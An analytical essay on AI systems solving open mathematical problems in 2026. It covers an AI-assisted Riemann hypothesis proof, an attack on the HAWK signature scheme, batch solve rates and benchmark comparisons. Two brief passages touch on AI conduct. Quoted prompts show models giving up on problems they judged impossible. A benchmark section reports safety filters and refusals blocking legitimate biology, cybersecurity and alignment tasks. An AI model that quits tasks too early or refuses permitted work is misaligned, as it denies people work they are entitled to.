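Alpöge says he contributed the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right situation for the real problem. Claude then began to outpace him. His main example concerns theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. A long chain of lifts could replace multiplicity, with each lift substituting for one extra order of vanishing. For a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge counts tens of such contributions from Claude. He also admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, and that for those parts he was paraphrasing a summary by Claude that might make no sense.

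The letter includes a timeline that Claude compiled by searching their work. It begins on October 6, 2026, with a construction called the Stepanov determinant, which Mowshowitz identifies as something OpenAI announced that day. Alpöge writes that he recognized an argument in OpenAI's results as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. On October 20 the pair switched permanently to the weighted count of primes, and on November 16 they reached the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions. This took 41 days, although the two had already worked together for months on other mathematics. If Mowshowitz is right, part of the starting material came from another company's AI system, and the human contribution was to see how it could be used.

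That is a form of research judgment, and it might have been the limiting factor. Claude's August attempt on the hypothesis had failed. Anthropic reports that Claude nevertheless volunteered to write up a new result it had found along the way and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The contrast with November suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but the comparison is weak because OpenAI's argument appeared between the two attempts and the November work took much more time. Quanta Magazine also wrote that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

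Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper. He had also produced a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with an explanation that a number different from ½ is either greater or less than ½, and he decided that posting it would be inappropriate. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the mathematical sketch in the letter read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

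The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the code within a day. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. Two of the checkers they ran on that export have been formally proved never to accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and intermediate results) on which they depend.

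Understanding of the proof has lagged behind. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewrite of about 300,000 lines and a compact edition of about 76,000, which also passed the checks. So most of the original 17 million lines weren't needed, and AI could help remove them within days. Mathematicians can use a bloated proof because Lean checks it for them, but if a company's researchers can't explain why a change to a model works, they don't know when it will stop working.

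### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Researchers at Leiden University and elsewhere designed it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the work by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no real messages.

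The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that several agents worked together with limited human guidance. People mostly managed the project and verified results by computation, and they contributed little expertise in cryptography. By that account, Claude devised nearly all of the technical approach.

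The project needed human management as well as money. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes some of the prompts that Anthropic shared, in which a researcher complains that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The researcher told the models not to change their targets and insisted on a result good enough to publish. At least some of these prompts concern a second project, an attack on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, so they may not describe the HAWK work exactly. But they show a person keeping the models on one question, pushing them not to give up too early and deciding what counted as success, all of which an autonomous researcher would have to do for itself. Without this direction, the models might not have found an attack, even though they were capable of it.

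Claude and the researchers tested the attack by computation, and HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to look for a mistake, accepted the result. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the weakness as real, and PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that the designers had withdrawn HAWK the day after Anthropic's announcement. It is harder to judge how surprising the break was. The Quantum Insider notes that researchers have broken several earlier candidates for such standards, one of them in about an hour on a laptop. But HAWK had survived two years of expert review, so the flaw probably wasn't easy to see. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that the HAWK and AES results differ greatly in quality, so they shouldn't count as two equal successes.

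HAWK is the closest of these cases to applied research. The target was a recent piece of engineering, and attacks on it can be better or worse, unlike proofs, which are either valid or not. Much AI research also involves taking a working system and finding a way to do something with it using fewer resources. The resemblance is weaker when it comes to checking results, because the resources an attack needs can largely be calculated, while the benefit of a new training method usually has to be measured at great expense.

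### Results in complexity and optimization

Two theorems from the week after the Riemann proof are closer to computer science. One, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of the better-known P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of terms in each grows very quickly with the size of the table, but a shortcut gives the determinant in only about n³ steps for an n-by-n table. The theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, both with Lean versions, as Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The complexity theorist Lance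 Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called the theorem the most important result of the year in his field, at least for now. Because rival companies each produced a proof, the success is hard to attribute to one lucky run or one gifted collaborator.

The next day OpenAI released an AI-designed algorithm for linear programming, the task of maximizing a quantity under limits such as 2x + 3y ≤ 12. Fast algorithms for it have existed for decades, but the guarantees on their running time depended on how many digits the numbers have. The new one is strongly polynomial, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps has a modest bound that depends only on the number of variables and limits. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), counts this among the two big open problems of her field, and OpenAI's AI solved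 the other one too. Finding better algorithms is part of AI research, so this result bears on it more directly than a theorem about primes does. But a guarantee for the worst possible input is weak evidence of speed on actual chips. Nobody can prove in advance that a new way of training a language model will need less computing, because that depends on the data and on how networks happen to learn.

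### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One rational solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent line at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many rational solutions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinitely many rational solutions, which is 1 here. Finding a curve of high rank is very hard, but given the curve and its points, a computer can quickly check that the points are independent.

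Such a search seems ideal for AI, and at first it was. *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* (Bischoff) reports that Claude took days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years. According to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, it found curves of rank 30 and 31, whereas the previous advance by humans had taken 18 years. By November, AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, published that month, is less favorable, noting that the searches used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 and that whether ranks can grow forever remains an open question.

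This looks doubtful as a limit on AI in general, given the Riemann proof of the same month. But the case does show that a score can improve quickly without progress on the underlying question. The curve race may also resemble everyday AI research more than any of the famous proofs, because it consists of applying a known technique with more effort and skill to raise a number. If Greenblatt is right that fairly uninspired work produces much of the progress in AI, a system with this limitation could still speed up that progress.

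The table sets out the four cases with the fullest records.

| | Unit distance | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis | HAWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | Erdős posed it in 1946 | OpenAI staff, after a rumor | Alpöge, as a student | Anthropic's researchers set the targets |
| Who supplied the route | The model, from known methods | The agents, while staff steered effort and pooled findings | Alpöge the direction, Claude much of the technical path | Claude, with limited guidance |
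| Reported effort | One internal model | 88 hours, then 17 for Lean; about 10,000 agents; millions of dollars | 41 days; one mathematician with Claude | 60 hours; several agents; about $100,000 |
| How people checked it | Experts read it and one improved it | Lean | Lean and several independent checkers | Computation; the designers withdrew the scheme |
| What the AI did untold | Assumed that Erdős was wrong | Found the vortex | Proposed a chain of √X lifts | Devised the attack |

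People chose the target in every case in the table. The AI contributed most to finding the route to a solution, and the amount of human help it got with this didn't correspond to how famous the problem was. The Riemann proof had the most expert guidance, and the unit distance result apparently had the least.

### What a single case can establish

A single success can refute a claim that AI can't do something. The unit distance result, for example, showed that a model doesn't need a person to supply the idea for every interesting theorem. Case reports also show what help people gave, and some kinds of help matter more for automated AI research than others. Alpöge took years to acquire his knowledge of number theory, but a scaffold could automatically send a model a sentence telling it not to give up.

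People may have given the AI more help than it needed. Testing whether Claude could have reached the Riemann proof without Alpöge would require running the same model on the problem many times, with and without his guidance. That experiment gets harder once the proof is public, because later models can learn from it in training. Participants can also leave help out of their accounts, because they remember the prompts but may know nothing about the model's training data. Most of these accounts come from the companies that sell the models or from their employees, who have an interest in the outcome even when they are as open about their prompts as OpenAI was over Navier–Stokes.

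Successes alone don't show how often AI succeeds. Five published solutions could come from ten attempts, a solve rate of 50%, or from five thousand, a rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's September effort is a partial exception, because the company said what else it had tried. Its agents worked on all six open Millennium Problems and solved one, Navier–Stokes. But one in six isn't a fair solve rate, because staff took agents off the other five problems as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising, and nobody knows what those agents would have found with more time.

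## Batch attempts: how often AI succeeds on lists of open problems

In a batch attempt, researchers give an AI system a list of open problems and report how many it solves, so the results include failures. When failures are left out, the reported cost can understate the cost per solution. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems and put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026) took this to mean $2,000 per problem and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If the system solved only one in ten of the problems it tried, each solution would cost $20,000.

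### The first counts

Google DeepMind ran one of the early batches with Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia as a loop of three parts. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser repairs them. The loop ends when the verifier approves the solution or the system reaches a preset limit. The team separated the verifier from the generator because a model often detects flaws in a finished answer that it missed while writing it.

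Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 questions that a public database of Erdős's problems listed as open. It solved four (0.6%) by itself. They also rated each result for novelty, on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "landmark breakthrough". They rated three of the four "negligible" and the fourth "minor", one level higher. They left out another solution, to a problem that Erdős posed in 1980, because an almost identical problem had appeared in a 2012 exam for Chinese high-school students.

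Research autonomy includes detecting failed attempts. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those answers were right. It therefore often detected that it had no solution, without help from Lean. But its own verifier had also approved the answers that were wrong. On easier competition problems, about 98% of its answers were right, so its self-checking seems to get less reliable as the mathematics gets harder.

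AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences (8.9%). Its solve rate was more than three times as high on the second list, so comparing two systems' solve rates means little unless both worked on the same list.

Small batches also give imprecise estimates of how often AI succeeds. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that its authors had already solved, so the problems weren't strictly open, although OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before that. OpenAI tried all ten in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five of the attempts were probably correct, and one that the company had been confident about was wrong. Staff sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning.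 Even if the ten were a random sample of similar problems, five successes would be compatible with a true solve rate from about 19% to 81%.

| System | List | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 conjectures on integer sequences | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI internal model, February 2026 | 10 First Proof problems | at least 5 | 50% or more |
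| OpenAI internal model, October 2026 | about 4,000 open problems | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9%, or 6% in full |

None of these rates accounts for how much a solution matters. Epoch AI tried to address this in its collection FrontierMath: Open Problems by having mathematicians rate each problem's significance in advance, from moderately interesting to a major breakthrough. Rating problems in advance is useful because people are tempted to decide that a problem was easy or unimportant once AI has solved it. The pilot version had 14 problems, and Epoch AI knew of no solution to any of them when it released the set.

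### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which reported solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model reported solutions or progress on about 9% of them.

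*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% solve only special cases. For example, a conjecture about all curves might be proved for just one family of curves. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. The 6% is approximate because the figure of 4,000 problems is rounded and because TechSpot describes the 372 as groups of results. A group might answer two problems on the original list, or none exactly.

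The 6% is far above Aletheia's 0.6% from eight months earlier, and Leech and colleagues describe the October problems as major ones. They judge at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, whereas Feng and colleagues claimed no major advance for Aletheia. They also mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% solve rate. The drop to 9% probably doesn't mean the model got worse, since a longer or harder list would also lower the rate.

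Some of the results may be wrong. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For the others, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website.

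Errors would have to be very common to change the overall conclusion. About 216 of the 372 results had no Lean proof at the time. If half of those were wrong, 264 results would remain, and the solve rate would still be 6.6%. The results with Lean proofs are also somewhat uncertain, because Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems.

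Individual results can be much less certain than the total, because some of them depend on others. One manuscript concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by then. If each of the three arguments independently has a 95% chance of being right, the full proof has about an 86% chance of being right. AI research also builds on earlier findings, but a mistaken finding there may go unnoticed for longer, because a mistake that makes a model slightly worse doesn't produce an error message.

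### How much help the model had

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That leaves much less room for human guidance than in the Riemann case, where Alpöge worked with Claude for weeks. Nobody moved the agents from one approach to another, whereas OpenAI's staff did so with the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. For these results, the model therefore had to plan the work, drop failed approaches and decide when it had finished.

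It's harder to tell what the prompts contained, because OpenAI published them, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, for only ten of the results. A prompt might contain only the problem, or it might also include a suggested method or the expected answer, and such a hint can save a mathematician months of work. OpenAI also supplied the problems, so the model didn't have to find a good question.

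At least one result, the most striking theorem in the release, didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, according to the company. Leech and colleagues take that to mean that it needed far more computing than the others. It is therefore a poor guide to what one prompt can do. The theorem concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on the center line of a vertical strip, where the real part is ½. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the edge of the strip that gets narrower higher up. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. It comes with a Lean proof of a nine-line statement that uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so the formal statement is unlikely to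 differ from the intended theorem.

The results also aren't mainly lucky finds. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 (21%) as counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by searching a huge number of candidates. For example, one of the manuscripts reports that Borsuk's conjecture, which holds that any shape in d dimensions can be cut into d + 1 pieces of smaller diameter, fails in dimension nine. Most of the other 294 results prove or disprove a statement about infinitely many cases, for which no list of examples would be enough.

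### What a solution costs

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The average covers only the results that OpenAI published, so a fair estimate of the cost per solution must also include what OpenAI spent on the other 3,628 problems.

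Suppose a successful attempt costs c and a failed attempt costs k times as much. There were 3,628 failures and 372 successes, or 9.75 failures per success, so the cost per success, including failed attempts, is c × (1 + 9.75k). If failures cost the same as successes (k = 1), this is 10.75c, or about $1,100 to $11,000. Counting only full solutions as successes raises it to about $1,700 to $17,000.

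Failures may well cost more than successes, because a model that finds a proof can stop, while one that doesn't may keep running until it reaches a limit. At k = 3, the price per result rises to about $3,000 to $30,000. If the model stopped early on failed attempts and they cost a third as much as successes, the price would be about $400 to $4,300. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model or paying experts to check the results.

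Even the higher prices are low for mathematics that specialists had tried and failed to produce. At k = 1, the whole batch of 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, comparable to the millions of dollars that OpenAI's executives said Navier–Stokes alone cost. A company can therefore afford to fail on more than 90% of its problems.

A 9% success rate might be very valuable in AI research too. A company doesn't need to solve any particular problem to improve its models, so 372 real improvements from a list of 4,000 ideas would be an excellent result. But the company would have to find out which ideas had worked. If each test required a $10,000 training run, testing all 4,000 would cost $40 million, or about $108,000 per success.

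### Who chose the problems

Erdős problems are convenient for AI because Erdős posed hundreds of short questions that need little background to understand, and the database gathers them in one place. Some have attracted serious effort for decades, but others may have had only a few hours of anyone's attention. A mathematician has little reason to spend a week on each of 700 minor questions, while an AI system can try them all. When it solves a few, that may be because nobody had looked hard at them. Feng and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since most of Aletheia's solutions were quite elementary even though the problems had been open for several decades.

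Neglect is a much weaker explanation for the October results. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. If OpenAI's list included all 500, the success rate was 18% on those and about 8% on the other 3,500 problems, which would account for the remaining 282 successes. If the list included fewer of the 500, the gap was even larger. On this measure, the model did at least twice as well on prominent problems as on the rest.

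This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI succeeded only where people hadn't tried. But it doesn't show that important problems are easier for AI, because OpenAI may have spent more computing on the famous ones, as it apparently did with the zeta function, or been more willing to publish partial progress on them. The ranking is also questionable evidence, because an AI system ranking problems by importance may favor those with a large literature, which would also give the model trying to solve them more methods to draw on.

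The range of subjects also makes it less likely that the model relied on one narrow trick, such as searching for clever finite arrangements. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging finite objects) and 26 in other fields such as logic, quantum computing, probability and representation theory. A trick of that kind would have had little success in most of these fields.

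Some of the titles sound close to AI research. One paper gives a faster method for multiplying matrices, the main operation in training neural networks. The standard method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers, and the new one takes about n^2.25. But earlier methods with such low exponents are faster than the standard one only for tables far too large for any computer, so a better exponent wouldn't by itself make training cheaper. The breadth of these results is strong evidence that the model's skill covers much of mathematics, but weaker evidence about experimental work, because each result is a precise statement with an argument that settles it.

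Later batches may be harder to interpret. Terence Tao, in a September 2026 passage quoted by Willison, warned that AI was mining the supply of good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". If AI solves the most accessible problems first, each new model will face a harder list, and solve rates could fall even as models improve. Tao also worried that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions once a rumor could trigger a massive AI effort to solve the problem first. Anyone compiling a new list would then have fewer good problems to choose from.

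### Solving and understanding

Collas (2026) quotes a 1994 essay in which the mathematician William Thurston argued that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. If he was right, a solve rate does not measure the main product of mathematical research. Tao took up a similar question in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he said that mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about the goals and values of their field.

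The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports Tao's concern that an AI-assisted proof can get efficiently from hypothesis to result without the side benefits of a human search. A mathematician who spends a year failing to solve a problem may still come away with a new method or a better question. Tao doesn't want AI systems to imitate journal papers, and he compares doing so to refitting cars for streets designed for people. He would prefer new arrangements suited to machines, such as libraries of rough proofs that people then refine.

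But a correct answer is arguably a discovery even if it is badly written. Once mathematicians know a theorem is true, they can build on it and stop looking for counterexamples. For example, four other papers in the October release already cite the theorem about the zeta function. Alpöge may also have taken the starting point for his Riemann proof from the release.

The objection that AI solutions may not add understanding is weaker for automated AI research than for mathematics. People want a proof partly for its insight, but a company can profit from a change that makes training cheaper even if nobody knows why it works. Research that builds on itself still needs results that later work can reuse, and a Lean proof lets researchers partly measure how reusable a result is.

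*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib, the shared library written mostly by people. It estimates how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved once and then reused. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the possible reduction in length, while OpenAI's achieve only 31%. As a simplified example, a proof that would take 1,000 steps with no reuse and 500 with perfect reuse would take 635 at Mathlib's level and 845 at OpenAI's.

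Aryal also found that intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. An intermediate claim normally saves work because a proof can use it more than once, so many of these claims seem to serve no purpose. But he traces most of the extra length to automation, the built-in Lean commands that search for a routine argument and often produce a long one. Among proofs that use no automation, the gap in reuse narrowed to 55% against 86%.

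Some of the remaining difference may come from the purpose of the proofs. Mathlib's authors write for a library that other people will use for years, while OpenAI's model had to settle one question at a time. *Lean Census* (2026) tested this idea by adding one-off proofs by members of the Mathlib community to the comparison, and found that they resemble the AI-written proofs in structure.

It doesn't explain how the AI-written libraries are organized. They register fewer instances, which are declarations that let Lean apply general theorems automatically. For example, once someone has registered that the integers form a ring, every theorem about rings becomes available for them. The AI-written libraries also mark more of their declarations as private, which keeps other files from using them. Both habits make a proof harder to build on, although *Lean Census* leaves open whether such statistics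 match what human reviewers mean by quality. The much shorter rewrite of the Riemann proof suggests that the models may be capable of tidier work than they produce by default.

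## Score comparisons: whether mathematical skill rises together with other skills

Solve rates on open problems don't show whether AI systems have improved as much at other tasks, but benchmark scores offer a way to check. If AI solved open problems because its general ability grew, models that improve in mathematics should improve about as much in programming, science and office work. If the skill is narrow, mathematics scores should rise faster than the others. The comparison needs a common scale, because a 10-point gain on a school mathematics test isn't the same amount of progress as a 10-point gain on a hard programming test.

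### One number for many benchmarks

Epoch AI built such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's score on a benchmark is then

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

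The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 0.2, for example, a model 5 points above the difficulty scores 73% and a model 20 points above it scores 98%, after which further gains in capability barely change the score. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but that is enough to compare models that nobody had tested on the same benchmarks. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

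A single number per model predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for about 81% of the variation on average. So a model that does well on some benchmarks usually does well on the others.

Mathematics scores also predicted models' time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. Ho and colleagues found that scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard problems with known answers, accounted for 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against 85% for the combined capability number. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, predicted the time horizon worse than guessing the average would have. The FrontierMath figure comes from only about ten models and may be a fluke, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if mathematical skill had little to do with software skill.

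### Why a good fit doesn't prove transfer

Mathematics and programming scores can rise together across AI models even if neither skill improves the other. Newer models tend to have more computing power, better data and longer training in every field their makers care about. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary quite well among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Suppose a company trained mathematics and programming as two entirely separate skills, and both scores improved by 14 points a year. The scores would be perfectly correlated across models, but canceling the mathematics training would not change the programming score.

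The wide range of models also makes the fit look better. Epoch AI lists scores from 54, for a small model released in April 2023, to more than 160 for the best models of mid-2026. Over a range of 100 points, a 6-point gap between a model's mathematics and software abilities hardly affects the fit. The fit is good mostly because a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything, which supporters of the narrow reading can readily accept.

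Training on mathematics may still improve other skills, for example by teaching a model to check its work or to drop a failing approach. To test this, a company could train two copies of a model identically, except that one gets extra mathematics, and compare them on non-mathematical tasks. Comparing released models can't replace that experiment, because they differ in many other ways.

### Where the scores come apart

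Epoch AI also calculates separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version in September 2026 but scored 164 on the software version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on software, at 167, even though its overall score of 164 was 2 points below Astra's.

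The best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) came out. At that pace, if the versions of the index share a scale, Astra's programming was about five months behind its mathematics. Astra scored 3 points below Fable 5.1 on software, a gap that would be less than three months of progress and could partly be noise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the overall score of Claude Fable 5, released in June, was 159 to 166. Astra's overall score rose from 166 to 169 by November, although a change of statistical method that month shifted the scores of strong models by only about a point on average.

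OpenAI in effect disputes the ranking, since its *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art in software engineering. It also reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems. A benchmark can't measure much improvement beyond 98%, so two models with nearly the same score could differ greatly at open problems. The comparison between mathematics and other skills may therefore miss some of the mathematical progress that started the argument.

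The most likely reason for such gaps is that companies train their models for different things. Ho and colleagues had already found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat these differences as weak evidence that the companies had different priorities. One skill can also improve while another gets worse from one model to its successor. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that in long office projects GPT-6 Astra analyzed material better than its predecessor but presented the results less well.

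Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174 on the overall index, 5 points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and says the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. The broad reading predicts this pattern, but we would also see it if Anthropic had trained each skill separately.

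OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed later that month, and its skills were more uneven. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it behind Fable 5.2 overall but ahead in robotics and scientific research workflows. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on 206 difficult tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% against 16.4% for Fable 5.2, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. Two groups of testers have now found the same relative weakness in two successive Astra models. Some other gaps on this benchmark come mostly from safety filters, which block certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, rather than from differences in skill. Kan and colleagues suspect that a Gemini model leads in biology mainly because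 its rivals refuse more often.

These gaps are real but modest. The models that lead in mathematics are also among the best at programming, science and office work, whereas Deep Blue, whose chess victory Marcus compared to the Riemann proof, could only play chess. The scores therefore count against the most extreme version of the narrow reading, but they are compatible with a milder one, in which companies have made models good at many separate tasks that a computer can grade.

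### Which skills sped up

A sudden change in the pace of progress is more informative than a steady rise because it shows which skills responded to a new way of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such changes in four measures: the overall index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and a score based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers fitted several curves to the earlier data and checked which best predicted later results.

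Progress had sped up on the first three measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models on each. These models came with much heavier use of reinforcement learning, and all three measures draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The overall index is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than its name suggests, because it gives so much weight to mathematics and programming benchmarks.

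Progress on WeirdML had not sped up, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. This counts against the broad reading, because WeirdML tests writing code to train small models, which is closer to AI research than solving mathematics problems is. WeirdML gives a model just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A skill that depends on trying, checking and trying again would help much less under those conditions, and AI research also allows few attempts when each one requires an expensive training run. But WeirdML had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change of pace.

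### Easy questions and long projects

An average score also hides how often a model fails at things it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants. An original was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

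Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the best five gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Independent mistakes would explain most of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time.

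The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy work, because its makers kept only questions that some model had already answered incorrectly. Errors in visual perception also account for 73% of the wrong answers, and AI research rarely requires counting mugs, although it does require reading graphs. More generally, small error rates add up quickly in AI research.

Suppose a research project has 50 steps, and the AI system gets each one right 97% of the time. If a single mistake spoils the result and nobody catches mistakes, the project succeeds with probability 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. At 99.9% per step, the probability would be 95%. A search for a proof can work with a much lower success rate, because one success in thousands of tries is enough and the failed tries use only computing time.

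A long proof also has many steps, and one wrong step can ruin it, but Lean finds the wrong step, so the model can repair it before building on it. In AI research, a mislabeled dataset or a badly chosen comparison may produce no warning, and the system may spend weeks on follow-up experiments that rest on the mistake. The rate of unnoticed mistakes therefore matters most. If the system in the example caught and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, its chance of success over 50 steps would rise from 22% to 86%.

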